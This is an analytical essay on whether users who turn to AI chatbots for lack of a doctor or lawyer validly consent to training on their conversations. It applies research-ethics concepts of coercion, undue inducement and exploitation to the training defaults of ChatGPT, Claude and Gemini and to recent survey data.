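# Is consent to AI training on one's conversations valid when one has nowhere else to turn?

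## The question and what makes consent valid

Companies that run AI chatbots commonly train later models on the messages and files people exchange with them. For consumers, this conversation training is usually an opt-out default, meaning the company trains on a person's conversations unless that person finds a setting and turns it off. Companies treat someone who leaves the setting alone as having agreed. Valid consent is agreement that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person. It is hard to say whether leaving the setting alone meets that standard for an ordinary user, and harder when the user came to the chatbot because they had no access to a doctor or lawyer. Research ethicists have argued for decades about a similar problem in clinical trials among poor people, and their concepts apply here with some adjustment.

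Two invented cases make the question concrete. In the first, a warehouse worker without health insurance buys a cheap blood test at a pharmacy, and the results indicate poor kidney function. He can't afford a doctor's appointment, so he opens a free chatbot and types in the numbers, his age, the painkillers he takes for his back and how much he drinks. The chatbot explains the result, warns him about one of the painkillers and describes the symptoms that should send him to an emergency room.

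In the other case, also invented, a tenant has nine days to respond to an eviction suit. The legal aid office has turned her away, and no private lawyer will take the case for what she can pay. She pastes her lease and her landlord's texts into a free chatbot, mentions that her brother has been living with her for months in breach of the lease, and gets a usable draft of her defence.

Both people accepted the company's terms when they opened their accounts. The training setting was on, neither of them looked at it, and the company later trained on both conversations. Both are better off for having asked. They also both face scarcity, meaning they need help and have no acceptable alternative source of it.

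### Two agreements

The worker agreed to receive an answer. If he also agreed to training on his conversations, that was a separate agreement to a different act, which happens later and mainly serves other people. This training is a secondary use, meaning a use of information for a purpose other than the one he gave it for.

The philosophers Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, explain why the first agreement cannot stand in for the second. Consent permits a particular party to do a particular act. By letting his doctor draw blood, a patient does not permit anyone else to draw it, or permit the doctor to hug him.

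The Belmont Report (1979), a founding document of American research ethics, makes a related distinction between "practice", which is designed solely to help a particular patient or client, and "research", which is designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. An activity that combines the two requires ethical review because of its research element. Answering the tenant is close to practice. Training is not quite research in the report's sense, since a company may only want a better product, but it resembles research in serving people other than the tenant. The company could reply that ordinary medical practice often benefits third parties too, and the report gives vaccination as an example. But a vaccine protects the neighbours through the same injection that protects the patient, whereas the tenant already has her draft when training begins and would have had the same draft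 without it.

Malaria researchers have had to keep consent to treatment separate from consent to research. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* (Chokshi, Thera and colleagues, 2007) reproduces wording from consent forms at African research sites. One passage tells parents that the hospital needs a blood sample from their sick child to choose the treatment. It then asks separately for about half a teaspoonful more for research, and promises the best possible treatment either way. Chokshi and colleagues also suggest asking in two stages, with the request to use the blood in research coming only after the immediate stress has passed. They concede that this is difficult in remote places, where researchers may not be able to find a patient who has gone home. A chatbot company has less reason not to wait, since the tenant will probably log in again next week.

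### What consent does and what it requires

A patient's consent makes a surgeon's incision treatment rather than a serious wrong. Nir Eyal reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* that many philosophers speak of consent's moral "magic" for this reason. Millum and Bromwich define valid consent to something as an act by which a person waives her right against that thing.

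The dispute over whether the tenant's consent is valid assumes that she has a right against the company's training on her conversation. Under this definition, she would otherwise have nothing to waive. Eyal describes the consent requirement as covering substantial interventions in a person's body or "private sphere", and a message about one's drinking or unauthorised lodger plausibly falls within the private sphere.

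Valid consent has four conditions, and the first is competence, the capacity to make a decision of the relevant kind. *The Separate Grounds of Competence* (Bromwich and Millum, 2026) explains that competent people can waive claims by consenting, whereas others may make certain decisions for people who lack competence. Illness and distress can impair this capacity, but the worker, though frightened, can clearly still decide, and so can the tenant.

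Valid consent also requires information. The Belmont commission noted that research codes generally require disclosure of the procedure, its purposes, its risks and expected benefits, and the chance to ask questions and to withdraw. In deciding how much detail is enough, it rejected the standard often used in medical practice, telling people what practitioners commonly tell them, because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. It also doubted the standard then popular in malpractice law, telling people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding about his care, because a research subject takes on risks that his care does not require and so may want to know more than a patient would. It proposed the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", who knows that the procedure is not necessary for his care and can decide whether he wants to help. The worker is something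 like a patient when he asks his question, but he becomes something like a volunteer when the company trains on it, so by the commission's standard he ought to know that training does not improve the answer he is getting.

Disclosure does not guarantee understanding, and ethicists disagree about how much understanding consent requires. The Belmont commission made investigators responsible for checking that the subject has understood. Millum and Bromwich require only that the person understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. Some of the philosophers Eyal discusses think a fair opportunity to understand is enough. The choice between these standards could determine whether the tenant's consent is valid. If she does not know that leaving a switch alone counts as agreeing, she does not meet even Millum and Bromwich's standard. Her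 consent might still be valid if a fair opportunity is enough and the company put the switch where she could easily find it.

The remaining condition is voluntariness, and the commission's definitions are still a common starting point. The commission defined coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person deliberately makes to get another to comply. It defined undue influence as offering an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward", or making a similar overture, to get compliance. The commission added that an ordinarily acceptable inducement may become undue influence when the subject is especially vulnerable.

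These definitions do not clearly separate coercion from undue influence. The commission classed a threat to withdraw health services to which a person is entitled as undue influence. HHS, the US health department, uses almost the same threat as its example of coercion in guidance to researchers, and it counts implicit threats as well as overt ones. The federal regulations do not settle the matter because, as Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009) point out in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, they refer to both concepts and define neither, while listing economically disadvantaged people among those likely to be vulnerable to both.

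### Invalid agreements and unfair ones

Critics of an agreement between a rich party and a poor one often make several charges at once, and these charges have different consequences.

One party coerces another by threatening to make her worse off, compared with some baseline, unless she agrees. The company would be coercing the tenant if it promised to store her case file and then, the night before her hearing, threatened to delete it unless she allowed training. Kiener, in *Coercion*, gives the standard view that consent obtained this way is invalid. On the usual tests, a free offer to someone in need is not coercion. Hawkins and Emanuel (2005), in *Clarifying confusions about coercion*, think people in research ethics misapply the word more often than not, and advise using it only for clear cases.

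Undue inducement is the term most ethicists now use for the half of the commission's pair that concerns offers. In the sense that matters most for consent, it is an offer so attractive that it leads a person to misjudge risks and accept a serious harm. The evidence that this happens is weak. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, cite experiments in which large payments did not change how people saw the risks of a trial, and one that suggests large payments may make people warier. Ezekiel Emanuel had earlier argued, in *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004), that charges of undue inducement are "almost always mistaken" because a trial that meets the other ethical requirements exposes nobody to a substantial risk of serious harm. His argument depends on prior ethical scrutiny of the trial, and no review board examines the worker's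 chatbot.

Ignorance can undermine consent even without a threat or a lure. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China*, report a survey of 170 cancer patients in drug trials at one hospital, in which 91.2% mistook the trial for standard treatment. These patients had agreed to something other than what was happening. A survey at one hospital cannot establish how common the mistake is elsewhere, but it shows that patients can sign a consent form while seriously misunderstanding the trial.

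Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of a person. It can happen even when the person understands everything, agrees freely and gains, because the unfairness lies in the terms of the deal. Malawi requires researchers to pay trial participants ten dollars a visit. Nyangulu, Mungwira and colleagues (2019), in *Compensation of subjects for participation in biomedical research in resource-limited settings*, think that giving participants no fair return would be exploitation, but that ten dollars may unduly influence people in a country where over 60% live on less than two dollars a day. Raising the payment makes exploitation less likely and undue influence more likely, so the two can hardly be the same problem.

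Only coercion, undue inducement and ignorance affect whether consent is valid, because they corrupt how a person comes to agree. Coercion and undue inducement undermine voluntariness, the latter by causing bad judgement, while ignorance means the person lacks information or understanding. Exploitation concerns what each side gets and violates none of the four conditions for valid consent. The Belmont commission made the same distinction, deriving consent from respect for persons and the fair selection of subjects from justice. Its historical example of injustice was the poor ward patients of the 19th and early 20th centuries, who bore the burdens of research while the benefits went mainly to private patients. This would have been unjust even if every ward patient had given perfect consent.

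If the tenant's consent is invalid, the company should not have trained on her conversation, because it had no permission. If her consent is valid but the deal is unfair, the company had permission but owes her better terms.

Not everyone accepts this division. *Compensation for cures*, which defends higher pay for volunteers whom researchers deliberately infect, treats exploitation, like coercion, as something that undermines consent, and desperation as something that can invalidate it. If that is right, desperation counts against the validity of the worker's consent whatever the terms. But a desperate person can give consent that everyone wants to respect, for instance to an unpleasant operation that will save his life. *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* makes a more careful proposal, which distinguishes two kinds of coercion. One undermines consent. The other is subjection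 to another's will, which is bad for the person but doesn't normally invalidate the agreement. This preserves the distinction between invalid agreements and agreements that are bad in some other way. It also explains why people who feel that a poor participant is under pressure may be right, even if the participant's consent is valid.

### Why trials in poor countries are the comparison

Trials in poor countries are the natural comparison because people often join them to get care they lack. In a Gambian study, *Community sensitization and decision‐making for trial participation*, 59.3% of respondents said they wanted to take part because they expected good health care and medication. They had limited access to other providers and knew that the benefits came with participation. No interviewee described research as the main job of the organisation running the trials. *Improving Validity of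 Informed Consent for Biomedical Research in Zambia* similarly reports that all the focus-group members who had been in earlier studies said free access to health services had motivated them. The worker and the tenant are in a similar position because they want help that comes with the other party's interest in them.

The comparison has two limits, one favouring the company and the other the user. A trial carries bodily risk, while conversation training carries risks of exposure and unwanted use, which are usually smaller but harder to see. Chokshi and colleagues give a closer example from genetics. A test of blood variants that researchers might plausibly run for a malaria project can also reveal that a child is not biologically related to one of the parents. Information can cause harm that nobody considered when they gave it. Still, most writers on consent think the requirements should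 tighten as the risk grows, so the lower stakes favour the company.

The second limit favours the user. A trial of a new drug cannot offer the drug without the research, because the research is the reason the drug is there. A chatbot can usually answer the worker without anyone training on what he wrote. Someone has to pay for the free service, and a company may say that conversations are part of the price, but this financial reason does not make training a step in producing the answer.

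### The positions

The simplest defence of conversation training is that the worker's consent is valid because the offer took nothing from him and added an option. *Payment in challenge studies* reaches a similar result for trial payments using the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's test of coercion. Against this, some hold that people without alternatives cannot consent freely because of structural coercion, which is pressure from social and economic conditions and not from a threat by the other party. In *‘Guidance should have been there 15 years ago’*, people involved in research in Malawi were divided over this objection. Others object only when a company demands consent as a condition of a service it could provide without it, and they can point to HHS's rule that refusing to join a study must not affect the services a person receives. Some argue that free help can itself be an undue inducement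 when need keeps people from weighing what they give up. Some critics set voluntariness aside and argue that consent fails because users do not understand the terms. Others accept the consent as valid but argue that the company still exploits the user, which raises the question of what a fair return would be. Finally, some think consent is the wrong safeguard. Eyal's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this possibility for studies of anonymised health records, where the main risk is a security breach that few patients could assess. Law, technical protection and democratic decisions might do more good there than asking each patient.

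## What chatbot users agree to and how many lack a doctor or lawyer

Whether the worker's consent was valid depends partly on what he agreed to and what he would have lost by refusing. The companies publish this information across several help pages and revise it often, so the terms below are those in force at the start of December 2026, with dates where a company has changed its policy. The question matters more if many people are in the same position as the worker and the tenant, and surveys from 2026 give a rough estimate of their number in the United States and Britain.

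### The default and the way out

The table gives the consumer terms of three widely used chatbots, as their makers describe them in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and Google's privacy hub for its Gemini apps.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training on | User has to choose | Training on |
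| How to refuse | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Say no at sign-up, or later in the privacy settings | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
| Cost of refusing | None; chat history stays | None; Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days instead of five years | Chat history |
| What continues anyway | Training on any conversation the user rates | Long storage of any conversation the user rates | Safety checks, some by human reviewers, and the making of anonymised data |

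OpenAI trains on conversations from personal accounts by default, including those of paying Plus and Pro subscribers. A user can refuse by turning off one switch under Data controls in Settings, and she keeps her old chats. People who use ChatGPT without an account also have the switch, but their choice applies only in the browser where they made it. The tenant could have refused in under a minute without losing any drafts.

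She would have had to opt out before pasting in her lease, though. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that opting out applies only to new conversations. If the tenant finds the switch a week after her hearing, the conversation about her brother is still available for training unless she deletes it. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, except those it has already stripped of identifying details and detached from the account, and those it has to keep for legal or security reasons. Deleting a chat also doesn't change a model already trained on it.

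ChatGPT's voice mode has a control for sharing data that is separate from the main switch, so someone who talks to the chatbot because he reads poorly has two settings to find.

Anthropic, by contrast, began asking consumers in August 2025 to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. New users choose when they sign up. Existing users got a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to accept the new terms and decide, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Users must answer, but those who say no get the same service as those who say yes. This differs from conditional consent, where a company withholds a service unless the user agrees to something the service doesn't require. It is not quite an opt-out default either, since on paper nobody is enrolled by doing nothing. How much this protects people depends on details such as which answer the pop-up preselects and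 whether a frightened person in a hurry reads it.

Refusing training on Claude also shortens the time Anthropic keeps a user's conversations, from up to five years to 30 days. The tenant's dispute lasts nine days, so if she allowed training, Anthropic could still have her admission about the lodger long after a court had settled the matter. The longer period applies to new chats and to old ones that a user resumes. Anthropic will not use a deleted conversation for future training, and it describes automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI likewise describes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Neither company gives figures for these measures, so it is hard to judge how much gets through.

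A single setting, Keep Activity, controls both whether Google saves a person's chats and whether it uses them to improve its AI, so a user who refuses to let Google use their chats this way also gives up saved chats. With the setting off, Google still uses chats to respond and to protect itself, its users and the public, with help from human reviewers. It also processes chats into anonymised data for improving its services, regardless of the activity settings.

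Losing the history matters little to the worker, who has one question about one blood test. It is a nuisance for the tenant, who returns to her case over several days and has to paste in the lease and the landlord's texts each time, or keep her own copies and reconstruct where she left off. She still gets the help, because none of the three companies makes training a condition of an ordinary answer.

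Google warns Gemini users that humans review some saved chats, explains how to stop this for future chats, and tells them not to enter anything they wouldn't want reviewed. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* reproduces the notice. OpenAI gives similar advice about sensitive information. This advice is reasonable for someone asking about holiday plans, but the worker can't follow it because he can't ask his question without mentioning his kidney results, his painkillers and his drinking.

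For companies beyond these three, the best-known comparison is *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). *User Privacy and Large Language Models* coded the privacy policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) using a scheme based on California's consumer privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats. The policies often lacked essential information about the companies' practices. Because the study relied on these documents, it couldn't establish what the companies actually did, and several of the terms have changed since 2025.

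### What gets past a refusal

ChatGPT users who have opted out of training can still allow it by accident. If they rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. If the worker had opted out and then clicked thumbs-up because the warning about his painkiller was useful, OpenAI could have trained on his blood results, his age and what he had written about alcohol, as well as the answer he liked.

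Anthropic treats ratings in a similar way. It stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's email address or other identifier before using it. People click a thumb to be polite or to complain, and they may not understand that, under the terms, they are also waiving a right over the conversation.

Temporary chats let people refuse training for one conversation at a time. OpenAI does not train on them, leaves them out of the user's history and may keep them for up to 30 days for safety. If the user saves one, it becomes an ordinary chat and the user's usual settings apply. Claude has incognito chats, which Anthropic does not use to improve its models even when the user has allowed training in general. Users of either kind of chat lose the saved record, so with ChatGPT or Claude it makes more sense for the tenant to turn training off for her whole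 account, since she loses nothing by doing so.

People may still read a user's conversations after she opts out of training. OpenAI lists four reasons why authorised staff and contractors may look at a person's content: investigating abuse or a security incident, helping with a support request or a fault, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out removes only the last. Most people would probably accept the other three as part of running a service, but they mean that the tenant's conversation is not private even if she opts out.

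OpenAI does make training unavoidable in one case. During sessions under Daybreak, one of its Trusted Access programmes for more sensitive work, it may use what people write to improve its models even if they have switched training off. OpenAI says this is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The worker is unlikely to be affected, but the arrangement shows how OpenAI writes its terms when it wants to make agreement to training a condition of access. The terms that cover his kidney question don't include that condition.

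Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or on what developers send through its programming interface, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic makes the same commitment for its commercial products in *Is my data used for model training?*, except for feedback that people choose to send.

When a clinic uses ChatGPT for Healthcare to help explain a patient's kidney results, OpenAI does not train on the exchange by default. The warehouse worker has no clinic, so he types the same numbers into a personal account, where training is on by default. This difference depends on the type of customer and may be unintentional, but it makes people with the least access to care more likely to have their medical questions end up in training data, unless they find the setting to turn training off.

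### OpenAI's promise about health conversations

OpenAI's special promise about health narrowed during 2026. This matters for consent because people rely on such promises when deciding what to disclose.

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI announced a separate space for health questions inside ChatGPT. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that "Conversations in Health are not used to train our foundation models." An early help page, *What is ChatGPT Health*, extended this promise to the files people uploaded there and the memories ChatGPT formed. The promise applied whether or not a person had connected any medical records. If someone raised a health matter in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving it into Health for the extra protection. OpenAI opened the space to a small group from a waiting list and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

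OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, published on 23 July 2026, that among people with access to the space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. OpenAI therefore redesigned the feature so that ChatGPT could draw on connected health records in any conversation, and began offering it to adult users across the United States. It also changed its promise about training. OpenAI would not train on connected medical records and Apple Health data, or on conversations that used them, "regardless of the model-training setting" the user had chosen. Every other health conversation now followed the user's ordinary setting.

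The July version gave strong protection to people who had records to connect but none to the worker, who has no doctor and so no patient portal. To benefit, a user needed an account with a supported American hospital system, with one of two named health companies, or with Apple Health, which requires an iPhone. If the worker had been admitted to the January trial and typed his results into the Health space, OpenAI would have excluded his conversation from training. From July, the same message typed into the redesigned product fell under the general default.

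In November OpenAI withdrew the part of the promise that covered conversations. Its *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026, says that OpenAI does not train its foundation models on the synced data. It also says that OpenAI may use conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from it, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. The current version of OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* has the same rule and tells people who object to turn off "Improve the model for everyone".

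OpenAI changed the wording between September 2026 and 19 November. An earlier version of that help page still carried the July promise in full and also described a change to permissions that OpenAI dated to September 2026. The new wording was in the notice of 19 November, but that is the date of the notice's latest update, so the sentence may have been added earlier.

When OpenAI launched the feature in July, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before using a person's records in a reply. From September, new connections took on the user's general plugin setting, which is "Allow low-risk actions" unless she changes it. That option comes after "Allow read actions" in OpenAI's list, so it presumably lets ChatGPT consult the records without asking each time. If so, someone with connected records who asks for a restaurant recommendation may get one that takes account of her diabetes, and the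 November rule allows training on that exchange if her training setting is on.

The remaining protection depends on a distinction between a record and a conversation about it, which is weaker than it sounds. A patient's potassium level in a synced lab report is off limits for training. If she asks what it means and ChatGPT repeats the number in its answer, the number becomes part of a conversation about the record. OpenAI's efforts to reduce personal information may remove her name but may well leave the potassium level, which is what a health model would learn from.

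A user who connected her hospital records in August had no reason to look for the training switch on their account, because OpenAI had told her that it did not affect them. If she left it on, OpenAI can train on conversations she has after the change, even though she has done nothing new. Millum and Bromwich's point that consent permits a particular act applies with some force, since what she agreed to in August expressly excluded this. OpenAI commits to posting updated versions of the notice and says it "may" also send an email about material changes. It does not say in the notice whether the new rule also covers conversations people had while the July promise was in effect.

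OpenAI can fairly reply that she may still refuse without penalty, and that improving health answers is a good reason to want the data. But she now has to notice something in order to refuse, whereas in July she didn't have to do anything.

### People who ask a chatbot because they cannot see a doctor

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026, online and by telephone, in English and Spanish. It found that 32% had used an AI tool in the past year for information or advice about their physical or mental health. It asked the 458 respondents who had done so which of several reasons had been major ones for them.

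Most of them used a chatbot for reasons other than lacking a doctor. About 65% gave wanting quick or immediate information as a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable looking into health questions privately. But 19% said they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

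Multiplying the cost figure by the share of adults who used AI for health (0.32 × 0.19) gives about 6% of American adults, or some 16 million of roughly 270 million. The same calculation for those without a provider or an appointment also gives about 6%.

The two shares can't simply be added, because one person could give both reasons. The worker would, since he can't afford a visit and has no regular doctor. If everyone who lacked a provider also cited cost, the combined share would stay at 19% of users, or 6% of adults. If nobody cited both, it would be 37% of users, or about 12% of adults. The true share is probably well below that maximum, since lacking money and lacking a doctor tend to go together. KFF also puts the margin of sampling error for AI health users at six percentage points, so the 6% of adults who cite cost could be anywhere from about 4% to 8%.

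Cost matters more to people with lower incomes. Among AI health users in households earning less than $40,000 a year, 32% named cost as a major reason and one in four named the lack of a regular provider. Access varies even more by age: 38% of users under 30 cited having no provider or being unable to get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Some of the younger users are presumably healthy and have never needed a regular doctor, which is a milder problem than the worker's.

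None of these figures measures scarcity directly, because a person can name cost as a major reason for asking a chatbot about a rash and still go to a doctor about chest pain. KFF found that 58% of those who used AI for physical health, and 42% of those who used it for mental health, later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Those who didn't follow up may still have had a doctor, since the AI's answer may have settled the matter. The poll may also miss some people in scarcity, because it asked why people used AI, and someone who gave up on seeing doctors years ago may answer that he wanted information quickly.

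Comparing insured and uninsured adults gives a partial test of whether lack of care is the main reason people turn to chatbots. KFF found no difference between the two groups in use for physical health, but 30% of the uninsured had turned to AI for mental health, against 14% of the insured. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, drawing on the same poll, reports use for either purpose at 40% among the uninsured and 31% among the insured. The effect of scarcity therefore seems to be concentrated in conversations about mental health, which are among the most sensitive people have with chatbots.

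Some 41% of people who use AI for health, or 13% of all adults, said they had put personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes into an AI tool. Of those who had, 65% were at least somewhat concerned about its privacy, though only a quarter were very concerned. They may have shared the information because their need outweighed their concern, or because the concern was too mild to change what they did. The poll does not show which.

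*Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports on the West Health–Gallup survey, which ran in late 2025 and came out in April 2026. About a quarter of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the previous 30 days. Around three in ten of those users, or some 7% to 8% of adults, said they had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit. That is a little higher than KFF's figure for cost, but Gallup's wording also covers people who could have paid and preferred to save the money. About four in ten users wanted help outside normal business hours, roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider in the past, and a similar share lacked the time for an appointment. These people may formally have a doctor and still reasonably feel that seeing one is not an acceptable alternative.

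The numbers are likely to rise. In a later poll, published in June 2026, KFF found that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

### People with legal problems

JUSTICE, a British legal charity, worked with the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, on a survey of 3,287 people across the United Kingdom. According to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), 1,428 of them had been through a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16%, or about 7% of the whole sample) had discussed it with a chatbot.

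Only 6% of the 233 chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on AI alone. This is a poor measure of how rare the tenant's situation is, because JUSTICE also counted search engines, government websites and family members as sources of help. These are hardly an acceptable substitute for a lawyer when someone faces eviction. The tenant would not be among the 6% if she had read the court's website and rung a helpline. But some of the 233 plainly had lawyers, including one who asked a chatbot to explain an email from their own solicitor in ordinary language.

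Where else people got help is a better clue. People who used AI were less likely than others with disputes to have got help from a solicitor or barrister, and somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice, a British charity that gives free advice, or to a legal advice helpline. That is consistent with people looking for cheap help wherever they can find it. Many of them asked about housing, employment, debt, consumer problems and family matters, which legal aid largely does not cover. So the tenant's need is ordinary, though the survey does not show how many people had nobody else to ask.

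Another strength of the survey is that 77 participants gave the researchers transcripts of their legal conversations. People asked for scripts to use on the phone with a bailiff, help with a landlord who wanted to keep the whole deposit, and reassurance about court. One wrote of being "scared about the process". Companies that train on legal conversations receive material like this. The 77 participants chose to share their transcripts with a study they knew about, which is much clearer consent than the tenant gave the company that trained on her conversations.

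The chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey were more likely to be young, male and employed, and the researchers worry that older people and others excluded from digital services will gain least. This limits the conclusions the survey supports about scarcity and consent, because the people with the greatest unmet need may not be using chatbots at all. If so, no company is training on their conversations, and the question of consent doesn't arise for them.

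### Where need meets a costly refusal

These surveys cover two rich countries, but the companies' users live all over the world. OpenAI estimated in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, and by July it put the number at more than 300 million. If 19% of those 300 million cited cost, the same share as among American users, that would be about 57 million people a week, but the American share is unlikely to be typical. It is probably higher in poorer countries, if the Gambian trial is any guide, since many of its participants had limited access to other providers. But people in those countries who can get online and use a chatbot may be better off than their neighbours, which would lower the share. OpenAI's July promise did not cover users in poorer countries, because the company began offering the feature only in the United States.

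Roughly 6% of US adults, and perhaps as many as 12%, have asked an AI tool about their health with cost or lack of access as a major reason. The number who had nowhere else to turn is probably smaller. In a British survey, about 7% of adults took a legal dispute to a chatbot, and an unknown share of them had no realistic prospect of getting a lawyer.

Almost all of these people can refuse training and still get an answer. With ChatGPT and Claude, they lose nothing by refusing. With Gemini they lose their saved chats, which matters most to someone like the tenant, whose problem lasts for days. The worker needs the answer and can't get it anywhere else, but he has no comparable need to agree to the training. However, Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at the University of California San Diego Health, told Swenson and Sanders that most AI tools have a setting to prevent training, but using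 it requires vigilance. That is hard for a man reading that his kidneys may be failing.

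## The view that consent is valid because the offer only adds an option

Poverty left the warehouse worker with few options. The company added one, and giving someone another option doesn't force him to do anything. Philosophers have developed this argument most fully for payments to research volunteers, using an account of coercion that starts from Robert Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969).

### Threats, offers and Wertheimer's test

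In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of Nozick's account, one person coerces another when he credibly tells her that he will penalize her for a certain act, he does so to keep her from doing it, and she holds back partly to avoid the penalty. By this account, the company coerces the worker only if it attaches a penalty to refusing training and he agrees partly to avoid that penalty.

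Ordinary bargains can have the same structure. A drug company selling an expensive life-saving medicine and a robber can both make someone choose between money and life. Nozick's successors distinguish threats from offers by comparing the outcome the person likes less with a baseline. A passer-by who keeps her wallet normally walks home unhurt, so a robber who will hurt her for keeping it is making a threat. A travel agent who refuses a holiday to a customer who won't pay is making an offer, because nobody was going to give her a free one.

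Alan Wertheimer turned this into a two-part test in his book *Coercion* (1987). In the version he later published with Franklin Miller, coercion invalidates a person's consent only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The rights condition: the other party proposes to violate the person's rights, or to fail in an obligation to him, if he refuses.
2. The alternatives condition: he has "no reasonable alternative but to accept".

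A gunman meets both the rights condition and the alternatives condition. Someone who threatens to pour your tea down the sink unless you sign a contract may meet the rights condition, but not the alternatives condition, because you can reasonably let the tea go. A surgeon who tells a man with appendicitis that he will probably die without an operation meets only the alternatives condition, because she isn't proposing to wrong him. *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, by the philosophers Joseph Millum and Michael Garnett, adds that the surgeon still doesn't coerce him if she charges a fee, provided he has no right to free surgery. The worker's position is closest to this patient's, and the use of his conversation corresponds to the fee.

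In his lecture *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Research*, Wertheimer (2012) argued that "Threats reduce options" and "Offers enhance options". He had helped to survey ethics committee members and others who work on human research, and about 82% agreed that payment is coercion when participants feel they have no reasonable alternative to taking part. Wertheimer called this view "attractive but mistaken". Most victims of coercion do lack a reasonable alternative, but it doesn't follow that the lack is what makes them victims. We still say that a man who takes an unpleasant job to feed his family has agreed to it. *Payment for research participation* (Wertheimer and Miller, 2008) likewise states that "offers of benefit cannot constitute coercion".

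They care about the word "coercion" because a mistaken charge of it can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Millum and Garnett imagine a trial that would pay about $100 to people living on less than a dollar a day. The local ethics committee calls the payment coercive and has the researchers cut it dramatically, so the participants bear the same risks and their children get less to eat. Hawkins and Emanuel want critics to identify the worry they actually have for the same reason. If a regulator decided that poor people cannot consent to a chatbot's terms and closed free accounts to protect them, the worker would have his test result but no explanation of it.

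### The two cases under the test

Suppose the worker is using ChatGPT, where he can turn training off and still get an answer. His consent to training is clearly valid on this view. The rights condition isn't met, because the company proposes nothing bad if he refuses. The alternatives condition isn't met either. Although scarcity leaves him without a reasonable alternative to the chatbot, he has a reasonable alternative to training, which is to ask the same question with training off.

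This result favours the company, but the argument about added options does little to support it. The company added the option of getting an answer, and the worker gets that answer whether or not he allows training. He receives nothing in return for consenting to training, so the benefit of the answer can't be what makes that consent valid. The defence has to be that he could have refused without losing anything and did not. That defence is weaker for someone who never noticed the switch than for a volunteer who took $100 and signed a form.

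A user may also wrongly believe that refusing will leave him worse off. Wertheimer recognises this as perceived coercion and gives the example of a patient who joins a study run by his own doctor because he mistakenly fears that his care depends on it. A frightened man facing a pop-up about data might similarly suppose that "no" will lock him out. Nobody has threatened him, so he isn't coerced under the test, but he feels much the same pressure as if somebody had. The company could remove most of that pressure by stating in one sentence next to the switch that the answers are the same either way.

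If the tenant uses Gemini, she loses the saved chats by refusing. Even if she had some claim to them, keeping her own copies is a reasonable alternative, so she is again not coerced under the test.

If the company answered only people who allow training, the worker's less preferred outcome would be no explanation at all. Scarcity could then satisfy the alternatives condition, but only if other chatbots imposed the same terms. Under the terms in force in December 2026, he could leave such a company, open an account with Claude, decline training there and enter the same numbers. If every company with a usable free service required users to allow training, he would have to allow it somewhere or go without an explanation.

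Even then, on Wertheimer's account, the company would not be coercing him. He had no explanation of his results before he found the chatbot, and if he refuses he will again have none. Unless the company already owed him an answer, it violates no right of his by declining to give one. Nor is the company coercing the tenant on her first evening, since she may have nowhere else to go, but the company isn't the reason. So scarcity can satisfy the alternatives condition, but it never satisfies the rights condition by itself.

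### Which baseline

The result for the changed terms depends on what counts as making someone worse off. *Payment in challenge studies* states Wertheimer's first condition as leaving the person worse off than he "would otherwise be". Nozick had already shown that this depends on more than the facts, using a case that Kiener quotes. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will not beat him tomorrow if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, since the slave stands to escape a beating, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nearly everyone thinks the slave who complies has acted under coercion.

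Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean at least three different things. These meanings give different baselines if, on the sixth of the tenant's nine days, with her defence half drafted, the company announces that from now on it will answer only people who allow training. The table compares her position with that of the worker, who arrives for the first time on the same day.

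| Baseline | Worker, first visit | Tenant, day six |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical: what usually happens | Threat, because chatbots usually answer people who refuse training | Threat, for the same reason |
| Expected: what this person was counting on | Offer, if he came expecting nothing | Threat, because she was counting on finishing her draft |
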